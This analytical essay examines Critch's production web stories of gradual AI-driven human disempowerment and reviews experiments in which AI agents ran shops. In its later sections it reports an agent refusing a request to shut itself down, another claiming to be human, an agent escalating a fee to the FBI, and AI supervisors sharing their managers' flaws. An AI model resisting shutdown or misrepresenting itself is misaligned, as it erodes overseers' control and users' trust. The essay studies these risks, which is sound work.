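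Fligstein and McAdam think a field is most likely to change fundamentally after an unusually strong shock, when some incumbents or their outside allies defect, or when nearly all the challengers unite. The slow production web stories contain no sudden shock. The obvious challengers, companies with human staff, have closed or automated, and the former employees have generous retirement packages. Defection is the remaining route to change, and the most likely defectors are board members, who will die with everyone else if the companies carry on.

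Their theory also complicates Critch's formula, because incumbents help write the rules. Trade associations and similar bodies, for example, usually protect the most powerful members of a field. So fields also cause mechanisms, and anyone who wants to reduce competitive pressure by changing the existing rules may have to overcome opposition from the companies they favor.

An attempt to change the rules can unite organizations that otherwise have little to do with each other. Fligstein and McAdam give the example of America's roughly 2,500 four-year colleges, which normally compete only within small groups of similar institutions. If a bill in Congress threatened the tax status of all of them, they would probably unite against it. A proposed law to shut down automated companies could likewise unite mines, builders and power companies.

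### Gilbert's account of roles

Thomas Krendl Gilbert's advice to look at roles and market structure before particular firms resembles his work on self-driving cars. CHAI's *Tom Gilbert Publishes Simons Institute White Paper* (2021) announced his study of the political economy of reinforcement learning in February 2021, about two months before Critch published the stories. A reinforcement learning system tries out actions and learns from a numerical reward, so its designers must decide what earns the reward.

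Gilbert (2021), in *Modes of Deliberation in Machine Ethics*, describes what this decision could mean for a city. Human drivers treat potholes, rudeness and manslaughter as different kinds of wrong, which the public handles in different ways. A company that trains a fleet of cars may put them all on one scale. If its fleet serves the whole city, the company in effect decides how much road damage the public must accept in return for faster trips. Gilbert considers this a form of monopoly power.

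The company also decides what its cars can detect. At a four-way stop, they might measure only the distance to other vehicles and not register pedestrians' eyes or drivers' hand signals. The city would then have to redesign its streets to suit the cars. Gilbert compares this to the power of a single dominant buyer and to regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of its regulators. He mentions jaywalking as a precedent. By the 1930s, pedestrians had learned to see themselves as a problem for cars and had largely given up control of the streets.

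Any company in this position would have to make these decisions, so replacing the company would not remove the problem. Gilbert proposes changing the position instead. An outside body would set limits on the damage, and the company would have to offer everyone fair access and let others inspect how it defines good driving.

Gilbert's example adds a harm that Critch's concept lacks because it doesn't depend on competition. A company with no rivals could do more of this harm. Reducing competitive pressure therefore wouldn't be enough if the remaining companies could still decide for everyone else what counts as good production.

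A reader of Critch's post saw a similarity to *The Narrow Corridor*, Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's book about how liberty survives between a weak state and an overbearing one. Gilbert replied that the RAAP concept is more about the proper relationship between markets and states than about protecting individual liberty. He rejected the idea that Enlightenment values naturally lead to a stable society that guarantees liberty.

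### What changes when software fills the roles

The British sociologist Anthony Giddens tried to end the dispute over structure and agency with his theory of structuration, which he set out most fully in 1984. He argued that structure exists only because people keep acting it out. English speakers, for instance, maintain the rules of grammar by following them, but they also gradually change them. Giddens stressed that people know a great deal about what they are doing and could act otherwise.

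Margaret Archer, another British sociologist, objected that Giddens tied structure and action together so closely that nobody could work out how one affects the other. She separated them in time, arguing that people inherit a structure from those who came before, act within it, and leave it the same or changed for those who come after.

One of Margaret Archer's examples was Cuba's literacy campaign, in which people who could read taught people who couldn't. Suppose each reader teaches one person a year. If 5% of the population can read at the start, the campaign takes five years, but if 40% can, it takes two. The people who run the campaign didn't choose the starting literacy rate, but they have to work from it. A board that begins to worry about automation when most of its suppliers already have no staff is in a similar position.

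Archer also thought that structures affect people through the way people reflect on their circumstances. They weigh those circumstances against what they care about, and some accept a loss rather than do what their position rewards.

The two theories suggest different dangers when software replaces people. On Giddens's account, software that repeats a company's routines exactly would preserve the structure while removing the people who might have changed it. On Archer's account, the people it replaces keep their interests but lose the positions that gave them influence. She distinguished organized groups, which can state and pursue what they want, from people who merely share a situation. Retired employees who no longer have a workplace or a union could easily become people who merely share a situation, although they could still organize as voters.

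Critch's concept does not distinguish someone who can refuse from something that can't. The omission is partly defensible because competition can make an isolated refusal pointless. But the outcome could change if most managers refused at once, or if someone with power over the whole industry refused.

AI managers might also refuse if their developers trained them to, but it is less certain that they would do so independently of each other. Gradient Institute's *Scaling sameness* warns that an unusual situation can cause many similar AI agents to make the same mistake at once. Each reaches the same conclusion with high confidence and none reports a problem, so the failure looks like agreement to a human supervisor. A thousand human managers would probably disagree about some orders, and a few might report them to the press.

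### Whether the control loop explains why automation spreads

Critch's account implies that automation spreads because it serves production. Philosophers call this a functional explanation, meaning one that explains something by its effects. Biologists can say that birds have hollow bones because hollow bones help them fly, since natural selection connects the benefit to the bones. Functional explanations in social science need a comparable connection, and the philosophers G. A. Cohen and Jon Elster disagreed about whether social scientists have to identify it.

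Cohen defended functional explanation in a 1978 book on Marx's theory of history. He imagined an industry in which companies grow because large-scale production is cheaper. He argued that we could have good evidence for this explanation without knowing whether managers foresaw the savings or competition eliminated the smaller companies. People before Darwin could likewise see that organisms have useful features because those features are useful, though they didn't know how this happened.

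Elster thought this was too easy, since almost anything benefits someone. In *Marxism, functionalism, and game theory* (1982), he urged Marxists to give up functional explanation and use game theory, the mathematical study of how agents respond to each other's choices. He had set five conditions for explaining a practice by its benefit to a group:

1. The practice produces the benefit.
2. The benefit is good for the group.
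3. The people who carry out the practice don't intend the benefit.
4. The group doesn't recognize the connection.
5. The benefit keeps the practice going through a feedback loop that runs through the group.

Automation inside a company usually does not meet the third and fourth conditions, because managers automate on purpose to produce more, and that intention already explains what they do. The closed trade network fits better, because companies choose fast partners to save time and nobody plans an economy that can do without people. The network makes its members faster, faster members win more business, and this draws more trade into the network.

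Critch's control loop therefore supplies the kind of mechanism that Elster asked for, provided that slower companies really do lose business. How quickly it works is another matter. Suppose automated companies start with 10% of a market and their sales grow faster than everyone else's by a fixed factor each year. If no company ever copies another, they reach 90% after this long:

| Yearly growth advantage of automated companies | Years to go from 10% to 90% of the market |
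|---|---|
| 5% | 90 |
| 20% | 24 |
| 50% | 11 |
| 100% | 6 |

Only an enormous advantage would transform an industry within the "few years" of the stories, so most companies would have to automate by copying others. As Fligstein and McAdam recount, Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell argued that organizations become alike because they imitate others that seem successful, follow professionals' advice, or give in to pressure from governments and other organizations.

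Practices spread faster when companies copy each other than when rivals have to fail first, but copying is a less reliable explanation because executives can copy a fashionable mistake. Automation could therefore spread through an industry without serving production at all. Critch's argument depends on competition to correct such mistakes, and the table suggests that this could take decades when the differences between companies are small.

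The loop also doesn't explain human deaths the way it explains automation. People running out of water doesn't help anyone produce faster. Their deaths are a side effect, and Critch needs separate arguments for why nobody prevents them.

Elster also objected that functional explanations require strange collective beings with purposes of their own. Schwartz, in *Functional Explanation and Metaphysical Individualism*, rejects this objection and argues that Elster's demand for mechanisms provides a better defense of functional explanation than Cohen's theory did. Schwartz's argument is useful to Critch, who wants to explain events by a process without treating the process as an agent.

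### Perrow's tightly coupled systems

Charles Perrow considered accidents unavoidable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. Parts of a complex system affect each other in ways that operators don't expect. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow each other with little slack, so a fault spreads before anyone can intervene. A chemical plant may have both features, while a university is complex but has plenty of time to correct a mistake.

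*When AI agents misbehave* (Woods, 2025) describes how one breakdown at Amazon's cloud service on 20 October 2025 cut off critical services for many seemingly unrelated organizations. Companies that rely on one another for every input and settle deals in minutes would have even less slack to absorb such a failure.

Critch suggests that building a tightly coupled system is itself a RAAP, because engineers often deal with the problems of one tight connection by adding another. For example, a factory that keeps no spare parts may need software that orders them as soon as a machine shows wear, and the factory then depends on that software too.

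But his main stories don't involve the kind of accident Perrow set out to explain, which begins when something breaks. In the production web, the mines and factories can use up the water while working exactly as their designers intended. Extra stocks and slower connections would help contain a breakdown, but they wouldn't stop companies from pursuing production at people's expense.

### Structural risk

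The concept closest to Critch's is structural risk. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) introduced it in *Thinking About Risks From AI* because analysts usually sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. Both categories focus on one agent, such as a careless engineer or a criminal, whose better behavior would have prevented the harm. They argue that in many situations the risk would stay about the same even if any one agent behaved differently. Similarly, after an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than who set it off.

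They consider how technology and structure affect each other. Technology can change the pressures on people. Some historians think European railways contributed to the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilize quickly and completely or not at all. Existing pressures can also make a technology more dangerous. In 2018, an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian it had detected early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they feared an oversensitive system would make the car look worse than its competitors. They also wanted to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the project.

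*Clarifications about structural risk from AI* (2022), which the AI policy researcher Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, calls Critch's concept "essentially the same idea" as structural risk. That goes a little too far, because a risk can be structural without a control loop that returns events to the same course. Railway timetables may have made war more likely in 1914, but nothing guaranteed that war would have come about some other way if the crisis had passed. Critch makes the stronger claim, which is easier to test and refute, but he says less about how a new technology changes structural pressures.

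The 2022 article also says that structure is a perspective on risk and not a separate category, so it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The same applies to RAAPs, since the deaths in Flash War result from both a malfunction and a policy of mutual threats. A co-author of the article later commented that the term mostly adds confusion, and wrote that things go wrong because of bad intentions, incompetence or incentives, and often a mixture of all three.

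The word "structural" can also affect whom people blame. In a discussion of *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy*, Rohin Shah said that it suggests nobody in particular was in the wrong, whereas people readily blame Boeing for the 737 MAX accidents. "Agent-agnostic" could leave the same impression. Other engineers at Uber might well have switched off the brakes under the same pressure, but the chief executive could have told them that the project's future didn't depend on a smooth ride.

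## Whether the concept explains more than incentives and equilibria

A skeptic could find the production web stories plausible and still see no use for the term "robust agent-agnostic process" (RAAP). Game theorists have studied since about 1950 how sensible individual choices can harm a whole group. Their standard example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players would do better if both cooperated than if both betrayed, but each gains by betraying the other, whatever the other does. The boards that drop their alignment check-ins for fear of falling behind seem to be in this position, and if they are, their incentives already explain what happens.

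Critch's own examples give the skeptic some support. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* lists earlier successes of agent-agnostic thinking, and the first is a 2016 game-theoretic model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues in which AI companies race to the bottom on safety.

### The boards' game

Suppose two rival companies, A and B, each have an AI manager, and each board either keeps its check-ins or drops them. The payoffs below are invented, with A's first:

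| | B keeps check-ins | B drops check-ins |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps check-ins** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A drops check-ins** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

A does better by dropping its check-ins whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B keeps its check-ins, and 1 rather than 0 if B drops them. The same is true for B, so both drop their check-ins. This is the game's only Nash equilibrium, and it leaves each board with 1 when each could have had 3.

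A regulator could change the result by fining any board that drops its check-ins. The boards could also sign a binding contract under which a board that drops its check-ins pays the other. With a fine or a payment of 2, A's choices look like this:

| | A's payoff if B keeps | A's payoff if B drops | What A does |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Keep 3, drop 4 | Keep 0, drop 1 | Drops |
| Fine of 2 | Keep 3, drop 2 | Keep 0, drop −1 | Keeps |
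| Contract with a payment of 2 | Keep 3, drop 2 | Keep 2, drop 1 | Keeps |

Any amount above 1 is enough if the offender always pays. If the regulator catches only some offenders, a fine of 2 works only when it catches more than half of them. Under the contract, nobody pays anything as long as both boards comply, but a court must be willing to enforce it, and antitrust law might prevent that.

Repetition can help boards keep their check-ins without a regulator or a court. Suppose that after each round there is a chance δ that the companies will meet again, and that each board keeps its check-ins until the other drops them, then drops its own for good. A board that always keeps them can expect a total of 3/(1 − δ). One that drops them immediately gets 4 once and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 4 + δ/(1 − δ). Keeping them yields at least as much if δ is at least 1/3. At δ =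 1/2, for example, the totals are 6 and 5.

This assumes that each board notices at once what the other has done. If it takes *L* rounds to notice, δ^*L* must be at least 1/3:

| Rounds before the rival notices | Chance of another round needed to keep check-ins |
|---|---|
| 1 | 33% |
| 2 | 58% |
| 5 | 80% |
| 12 | 91% |

Check-ins happen in private, so a rival might take a long time to notice that they had stopped. Repetition also doesn't guarantee cooperation, because if each of two boards expects the other to drop its check-ins for good, neither has a reason to keep its own.

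The skeptic's argument holds up so far. The game explains why the boards drop their check-ins, and it also shows how large a fine would have to be to prevent that, which the RAAP concept can't show.

But the payoffs leave out the end of the story, in which the board members die. If both boards get −100 when both drop their check-ins, the game changes from a prisoner's dilemma to Chicken, because a board that expects its rival to drop its check-ins does better to keep its own and get 0 instead of −100. The prisoner's dilemma fits the stories only if the boards don't foresee the disaster, or if there are so many companies that one board's choice hardly affects it.

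### When nobody chooses the outcome

Evolution can produce the same result without any foresight or choice. Imagine a large industry in which every company has a fixed policy on check-ins and companies meet in random pairs. They earn the payoffs of the original game, and the number of companies with each policy in the next round is proportional to what those companies earned. If 99% of them keep check-ins at the start, the industry develops as follows:

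| Round | Companies that keep check-ins | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 2.98 |
| 10 | 83% | 2.66 |
| 15 | 40% | 1.79 |
| 19 | Less than 1% | 1.01 |

No board ever changes its mind. Companies without check-ins always earn 1 more than the others, so they multiply, even though their spread makes the whole industry poorer.

A fine of 2 works here too, because companies without check-ins then earn 1 less than companies with them. The fine would work even on companies whose software couldn't understand it. Negotiation wouldn't work on companies with fixed policies, because they can't agree to change those policies.

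Selection also responds differently to distant disasters. Boards that foresaw their own deaths might hold back, as in Chicken, but selection in this example depends only on what companies earn now, so a disaster in round 30 would not slow the spread in the first 19 rounds. It therefore matters whether competition works mainly through boards' choices or through some companies replacing others, a difference that the term "agent-agnostic" does not capture.

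Critch thinks factories that build more factories may be more likely in a world with many powers than in a world with one, because competition selects for whoever produces things faster. This is a real prediction, but it follows from selection alone.

### Equilibria that people can't leave

Critch also cites *Inadequate Equilibria*, a 2017 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky. The book is about systems that stay bad because nobody can fix them alone, even though many people can see what is wrong. Critch reads it as an account of how societies get stuck with bad RAAPs, if "stuck" means that a system resists attempts to change it.

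Critch also mentions Scott Alexander's 2014 essay *Meditations on Moloch*. Alexander asks who keeps a system going if everyone hates it, and his answer is an ancient god, Moloch, rather than anyone in the system. More than one of Critch's colleagues thought of Moloch when he described the production web to them.

An equilibrium is a state in which a system stays, but the production web keeps changing for years, from a little automation to complete automation. Critch's concept covers this change as well as the state it ends in. But calling both a RAAP obscures an important difference between two kinds of trap, and Critch's examples include both kinds.

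The group walking to a restaurant is playing a coordination game, in which people mainly want to do what the others do. If the group decides to eat somewhere else, nobody gains by going to the first restaurant alone, so the new plan needs no enforcement. The boards are in a prisoner's dilemma. Even if they all agreed to restore their check-ins, each would gain by breaking the agreement. Critch's point that persuading everyone may be easier than persuading one person is therefore convincing for the walkers, but much less so for the boards.

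Suppose there are 100 boards, and important customers avoid companies without check-ins once enough companies have them. Each board then keeps its check-ins in the next round if at least 60 boards kept them in this one. If no company has check-ins, a campaign that persuades 59 boards to adopt them has no lasting effect, because all 59 drop them in the next round, but one that persuades 60 brings in the other 40 too. In the prisoner's dilemma, even persuading all 100 would have an effect for only one round. Anyone who wants to intervene needs to know which situation the companies are in, and game theory provides a way to distinguish the two.

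### What the concept claims beyond this

Critch's most distinctive claim is that one prediction holds across many ways of assigning the roles. Part of this is familiar from game theory, since exchanging the players in a symmetric game, such as the one between the two boards, makes no difference. But the production web stories differ in more than who does what. Banks drop out of 1a but stay in business in 1c, so a game theorist would have to write two games with different players and choices. The claim that both lead to the same outcome goes beyond either game. If true, it could save a forecaster from guessing which game people will play.

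A Nash equilibrium also doesn't guarantee recovery after a disturbance. A pencil balanced on its point is in equilibrium, but it doesn't return there after a push. Whether an economy returns to its old course depends on how companies react when something changes. Models of learning and evolution already cover this, so here the concept mostly gathers existing ideas under one name.

Critch also recommends looking for control loops outside the usual "cast" of a story. Someone who starts with the boards' game might never ask where its payoffs come from. A board that alone drops check-ins gets a payoff of 4 because customers, investors and lenders prefer fast companies, and any of these groups could change that payoff. The advice is a useful habit of thought, but it doesn't provide a testable prediction.

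The prediction across castings also covers less than it seems. The earlier example with five firms showed that industries with the same level of automation can treat people very differently. Christiano pointed out in the comments that competition rewards companies for producing, whether or not they value production. A company that invested for the sake of its shareholders would look the same from outside as one that valued production, until it paid them.

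### What it lacks

Critch gives no formal definition of a RAAP, only an informal one that he advises against using. He also gives no measure of how robust a process is, and no test that could disprove a claim that a process is a RAAP.

The explanation could also be circular if someone infers a control loop from a process's robustness and then uses the loop to explain that robustness. To avoid this, a researcher would have to measure the loop separately from the robustness.

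A more exact version seems possible. As a sketch, let *X*(*σ*, *d*) be the outcome when *σ* assigns agents to roles and *d* is a disturbance, and let *T* be the set of outcomes that count as "the same". Two numbers could then replace the two adjectives:

- **Agnosticism:** the share of assignments *σ* for which the undisturbed outcome falls in *T*.
- **Robustness:** the largest number of agents that someone can hold back for one round without keeping the outcome out of *T* for good.

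In the example of 100 boards with a threshold of 60, agnosticism is 100% because the boards are identical. Robustness is 59 for the state without check-ins and 40 for the state with them. Game theorists already compare equilibria similarly, by counting how many simultaneous mistakes it would take to dislodge them.

Choosing *T* before seeing the result is the hard part. If *T* is "humans lose control eventually", no evidence can count against the claim, because a defender can always say the process needs more time. A testable version would have to name the industries, and might predict that within ten years of the first fully automated competitor, companies without human managers will make 80% of each industry's sales, whichever company automates first. If that prediction failed in a few unprotected industries, it would be a serious problem for the theory.

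Critch applies the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process to restaurant trips, markets, wars, safety standards and regulation. One commenter argued that the slow stories would also work without advanced AI, since people with chainsaws, bulldozers and supertankers could exhaust the planet through the same process, but more slowly. That may be true, but a concept that fits so many cases explains little about any one of them until someone adds the details.

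Researchers who study groups of AI agents have since tended to divide the subject into smaller parts. By 2025, some were treating selection pressures, commitment problems, network effects and emergent agency (a group behaving as if it had goals or abilities that its members lack) as separate risk factors. The production web would involve at least selection pressures and commitment problems. Separate factors are easier to measure and simulate than one broad process, but this approach loses the most original part of Critch's idea, his claim that different combinations of factors could lead to the same outcome.

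### Whether mechanism design needs the term

Critch's remedy for dangerous RAAPs is mechanism design, which starts from a list of players, their options and their preferences. The fine of 2 is a very simple mechanism, and it was derived from one small table without using the concept of a RAAP.

The concept could still help at an earlier step, when deciding whom the rules should cover. A law requiring company boards to hold check-ins would miss the decentralized autonomous organizations in story 1d, for which Critch describes no boards. A designer who expected other agents to take over the companies' role would write the law for anyone who runs a business with AI. Competent legislators often do this already, but they also leave gaps.

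The concept could also lead a designer to an easier remedy. Suppose large customers favor suppliers that keep check-ins, so a company that drops them alone gets 2 instead of 4. The prisoner's dilemma then becomes a coordination game. Each board prefers to keep its check-ins if it expects the other to, because 3 is better than 2, so an agreement to keep them holds without fines. The boards still have to reach that agreement, because each would also drop its check-ins if it expected the other to. Economists could find this remedy without Critch's help, but only if they thought to include the customers.

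Critch claimed less for the concept of a robust agent-agnostic process than his critics sometimes assumed. When Kosoy questioned whether the stories showed a need for a new kind of technical research, Critch replied that he hadn't meant to argue for one. He wanted research in existing fields, and he hoped the concept could serve as "a handle for noticing structure in multi-agent systems".

Critch complained that the researchers who think technically about existential risk from AI hardly overlapped with those who think technically about agent-agnostic processes. A shared term might help the two groups find each other. Uesato thought the complaint was partly unfair, because many people concerned with AI safety already thought about such processes under other names. Critch accepted this and said he should have asked for more communication between the groups. On this modest reading, the term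 may be useful to people who have only asked which AI system might go wrong, though researchers in mechanism design don't need it.

### The dispute over agency

LessWrong users evidently valued Critch's account of the disaster about as much as the one in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story*. When they voted on which posts from 2021 had lasting value, Critch's post came 20th and Christiano's 18th, according to *Voting Results for the 2021 Review*. Both posts won $400, in the third tier of prizes, according to *Prizes for the 2021 Review*.

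In a review that appears in *Highlights and Prizes from the 2021 Review Phase*, Adam Shimi wrote that the danger "is not about agency" and that the same problems arise "even in a purely structural setting, where agency doesn't matter". He made everyone he mentored study the post, although he found most such scenarios, and some of this one's assumptions, unconvincing.

LessWrong's *Multipolar Scenarios* lists Shimi's review as the post's only one. Someone replying to that review objected that the post is "a distraction". They accepted that the post proves the structural perspective can work and that some important problems have nothing to do with agency. But they thought the biggest problems do involve agency, and said their opinion was similar to Kosoy's and Christiano's.

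Shimi wrote that Eric Drexler's work already contained the insight, though he called Drexler's model of Comprehensive AI Services "completely unreadable". According to *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk*, the model suggests that superintelligence may arrive through narrow systems built for particular tasks rather than through general agents. Drexler's model is about what kind of AI people will build, which is a different idea from Critch's. Critch's stories include many agents, such as boards, AI managers and governments, and his point is that it matters little which of them takes each step.

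The selection example partly supports Shimi, since companies with fixed policies can ruin an industry without planning anything. But selection alone doesn't explain the later parts of the stories, where the companies negotiate inventively and end up with facilities too well defended for people to shut down. They probably could not do this without systems that anticipate and plan for what people will do. Agency may therefore be unnecessary for the danger to arise but still be what makes it so hard to escape.

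One commenter on the post doubted that the line between the two was sharp, since individual people are clearly agents and large corporations are weakly so. The commenter expected advanced AI to fill in the rest of the spectrum. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* leaves open how far AI will develop in this direction. It outlines four scenarios, based on whether agency and power-seeking arise by default, and suggests a different strategy for each. If the right strategy depends on which scenario holds, neither Shimi nor the person who replied to him could settle research priorities from the stories alone.

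## What experiments with AI-run businesses show

When Critch published his stories in 2021, nobody could test whether AI managers would behave as he described. Since 2025, companies and researchers have put AI agents in charge of simulated and real businesses, nearly all of them shops. These experiments provide some evidence about whether AI agents can keep a business running and what they do to beat rivals, but very little about whether they would come to supply each other.

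### A simulated vending machine

Many of the experiments come from Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses. *Vending-Bench* (2025), by its founders Backlund and Petersson, describes a simulation in which an agent manages one vending machine. The agent starts with $500 and pays a fee of $2 a day. It looks for wholesalers on the web, orders goods by email and sets prices, while a second agent stands in for the person who would fill the machine and collect the cash. Another AI model writes the wholesalers' replies. Customers buy less when prices are too high and more on certain days of the week.

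A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row. The score is the agent's net worth, which includes unsold stock. Each model had five runs, and one person with no special preparation did the task once, for five hours. Some of the results were:

| | Average net worth | Worst run |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 |
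| Human, one attempt | $844 | $844 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 |

The best model earned more than the person on average, but it was much less reliable. Failures usually began with a small mistake about a delivery. An agent would try to load goods on the morning they were due, before they had arrived, and then treat the missing goods as a crisis. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed and, when it was still charged the daily fee, reported the charge to the FBI as a cybercrime. Claude 3.5 Haiku gave a supplier one second to pay damages for goods that the supplier had in fact sent.

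A full working memory doesn't explain why the agents broke down. Backlund and Petersson found that most models stopped selling some time after their memory filled, and that agents with more memory did worse.

Breakdowns like these would be a bigger problem for a production web than for a single shop. Suppose a company needs ten suppliers, and each has a one-in-five chance of breaking down during the year. The chance that all ten keep delivering is 11%. The company could find substitutes only if other automated suppliers were available and didn't make the same mistake.

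Newer models are far better at this. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a full simulated year and includes dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end, averaged over five runs. *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems* gives two scores from before the summer of 2026, and the Japanese technology site TechFeed gives the record from July:

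| Model | Average balance after a year | Share of $63,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | $5,478 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $8,018 | 13% |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | 18% |

The $63,000 is Andon Labs' estimate of what a strong human strategy could earn, not an amount anyone has earned in the simulation. The best model turned $500 into $11,182, so if the estimate is right, it missed more than four-fifths of the available money. But a business can survive while using its opportunities poorly, and survival matters more for the early part of Critch's stories.

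By October 2026, researchers had built several similar tests. *AutoVend* (2026) lists simulations of online stores, a cross-border shop and a supermarket, and adds one of an agent running vending machines at several sites. These tests mainly measure how much money agents make from selling. Critch's companies also have to make steel, generate electricity and build robots, which is much harder to simulate convincingly.

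### Anthropic's office shop

Anthropic and Andon Labs repeated the experiment with a real shop, made up of a small refrigerator, some baskets and a payment tablet in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claude Sonnet 3.7, nicknamed Claudius, ran the shop for about a month in 2025. Claudius chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on the messaging service Slack. It could also search the web and keep notes. Andon Labs' staff restocked the shop for an hourly fee and, without Claudius knowing, acted as the wholesaler.

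Claudius lost money, mainly by being too generous. It gave discount codes to customers who pressed for them and sold metal cubes at a loss. When someone offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, it only promised to keep the request in mind. For one night and the following morning, it claimed to be a person and offered to deliver products wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

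This is almost the opposite of what goes wrong in the production web. Anthropic suspected that training Claude to be helpful had made it too willing to please customers, and one remedy it suggested was to train models by rewarding sound business decisions. The companies in Critch's scenario get their objectives in much the same way. So Claude's kindness to customers before such training is poor evidence of how a commercial AI manager would behave after a few years of it.

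The second phase went better. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), published in December, describes a shop run by newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius now had software to track customers and suppliers, could always see what it had paid for its stock, and could compare prices on websites. It also opened machines in New York and London, and weeks with a loss became rare. A person still had to approve its purchases.

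One of the most useful changes was to make Claudius follow procedures, such as checking the price and delivery time before answering a request for a new product. Its prices rose and its customers waited longer, but its promises became more realistic. Unlike the companies in Critch's account of the boards, Claudius made more money when it decided more slowly and carefully, but it had no rival that could take its customers while it checked.

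Anthropic also gave Claudius an AI chief executive called Seymour Cash, which set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions. Discounts fell by about 80% and gifts by half. But Cash approved special treatment for customers about eight times as often as it refused, and it tripled the number of refunds. Sometimes the two agents spent the night exchanging messages about "eternal transcendence". Anthropic thought the shop might have become profitable despite Cash. It noted that Cash had many of the same weaknesses as Claudius because both ran on the same model.

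A board or regulator that uses AI to supervise AI managers would have the same problem if the supervisor were a near copy of the manager. In the shop, people caught the errors that mattered. Both agents were ready to sign a contract for onions at a fixed future price until an employee told them this was illegal, as it has been in the United States since 1958. Claudius tried to hire a security guard for less than the minimum wage. It also announced that an employee named Mihir had won an election for chief executive, and the organizers had to put Cash back in charge.

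Outsiders did more damage than these customers did with their tricks. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) recounts that Wall Street Journal reporters talked an AI-run machine into giving away its entire stock, and it went bankrupt. An AI-run company that dealt with strangers would have to resist people far more intent on taking its money than these reporters were.

### AI managers with human staff

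By August 2025 Andon Labs had put seven vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies, according to its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). In April 2026 it opened Andon Market, a San Francisco gift shop managed by an AI agent called Luna. According to SFist's *New Boutique in SF's Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026), Luna runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, had to set up the shop for less than $100,000, and failed to schedule any staff for opening day.

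This is the closest real counterpart to Critch's management-first story, because software gives the orders and people carry them out. Luna found contractors to renovate the shop, advertised jobs, interviewed applicants and hired two sales assistants. Spider's Web's *Jedyny taki sklep na świecie. Żabka Nano przy tym się chowa* (2026), a Polish article that draws on the New York Times, reports that Luna then kept ordering candles and put on sale 1,000 toilet seat covers it had bought for the staff toilet. Its scheduling errors also closed the shop for several days. The shop has no price tags, so customers have to pick up a telephone and ask Luna for prices.

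bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian article based on Bloomberg's reporting, puts the shop's early losses at about $13,000. Luna estimated that it had to take in about $500 a day to break even. That looks too low if Luna meant sales. The rent is $7,500 a month, and two full-time assistants at about $23 an hour cost roughly $8,000. Rent and wages therefore come to about $510 a day before Luna has paid for a single candle.

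Luna predicted a profit within three months. The founders thought that was unlikely, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*, and had told reporters from the start that they didn't expect to make much money. In September, Slashdot relayed a report from the news site SFGate, which had visited Andon Market and found no customers, nothing useful to buy and rapid losses. The shop's neighbors are therefore under no competitive pressure to copy it.

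Luna also struggled to apply its own rules. Stan (2026) reported in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* that in August Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after someone reminded it of a lateness policy it had written. Barmann (2026), in *That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human*, saw no clear purpose for the shop except to advertise Andon Labs. A company that gains from attention may not mind its shop's odd mistakes, so the funniest anecdotes are an unreliable measure of how often an AI manager fails.

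Andon Market is less autonomous than Lukas Petersson, who runs Andon Labs, suggests. He told Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine*, that these businesses have no human decision-makers and that he doubted people could run the office vending machine much better. But Andon Labs legally employs Andon Market's staff, guarantees their pay, and handles personnel matters, such as when Luna cancels a shift. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post written in Luna's name, describes Luna making dozens of decisions a day, most without human input, and asking a human "Board" for help with broken tools or uncertain strategy.

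Andon Labs has also opened a café in Stockholm with an AI manager called Mona. The café passed an inspection by the Swedish labor authorities, which suggests that an AI manager can satisfy at least some rules that protect employees. But according to Andon Labs, quoted in Willison (2026), Mona also ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, where they would probably have exploded.

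Petersson accepts that AI does best in simple businesses. When about 25 journalists at Fortune tested another of his agents, Vendo, it lost track of orders, recorded goods as bought when they weren't, and ordered everything the night before the deadline. He still expects AI to be able to run a company like Walmart in about two years and a health care company in about five. He also thinks the main danger to existing companies will come from new ones with no human staff. That is close to Critch's prediction, but Petersson sells the technology and has an interest in making it seem near.

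Vendo also refused when a journalist asked it to terminate itself and return control to a person. A good human shop manager wouldn't resign because a customer asked, so the refusal is less ominous than it sounds. It would be much more worrying if an agent refused the same request from its owner. Andon Labs, which controls the software and the money, could still have switched Vendo off.

### What AI sellers do to beat their rivals

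In the Arena, the multi-agent version of Vending-Bench, several agents run vending machines at the same location and can email each other, trade goods and send money. Three agents competed in the round of 24 July 2026, each knowing that the others were AI but not which models they were. TechFeed reported final balances of about $7,400 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, $7,000 for Claude Opus 5 and $3,200 for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

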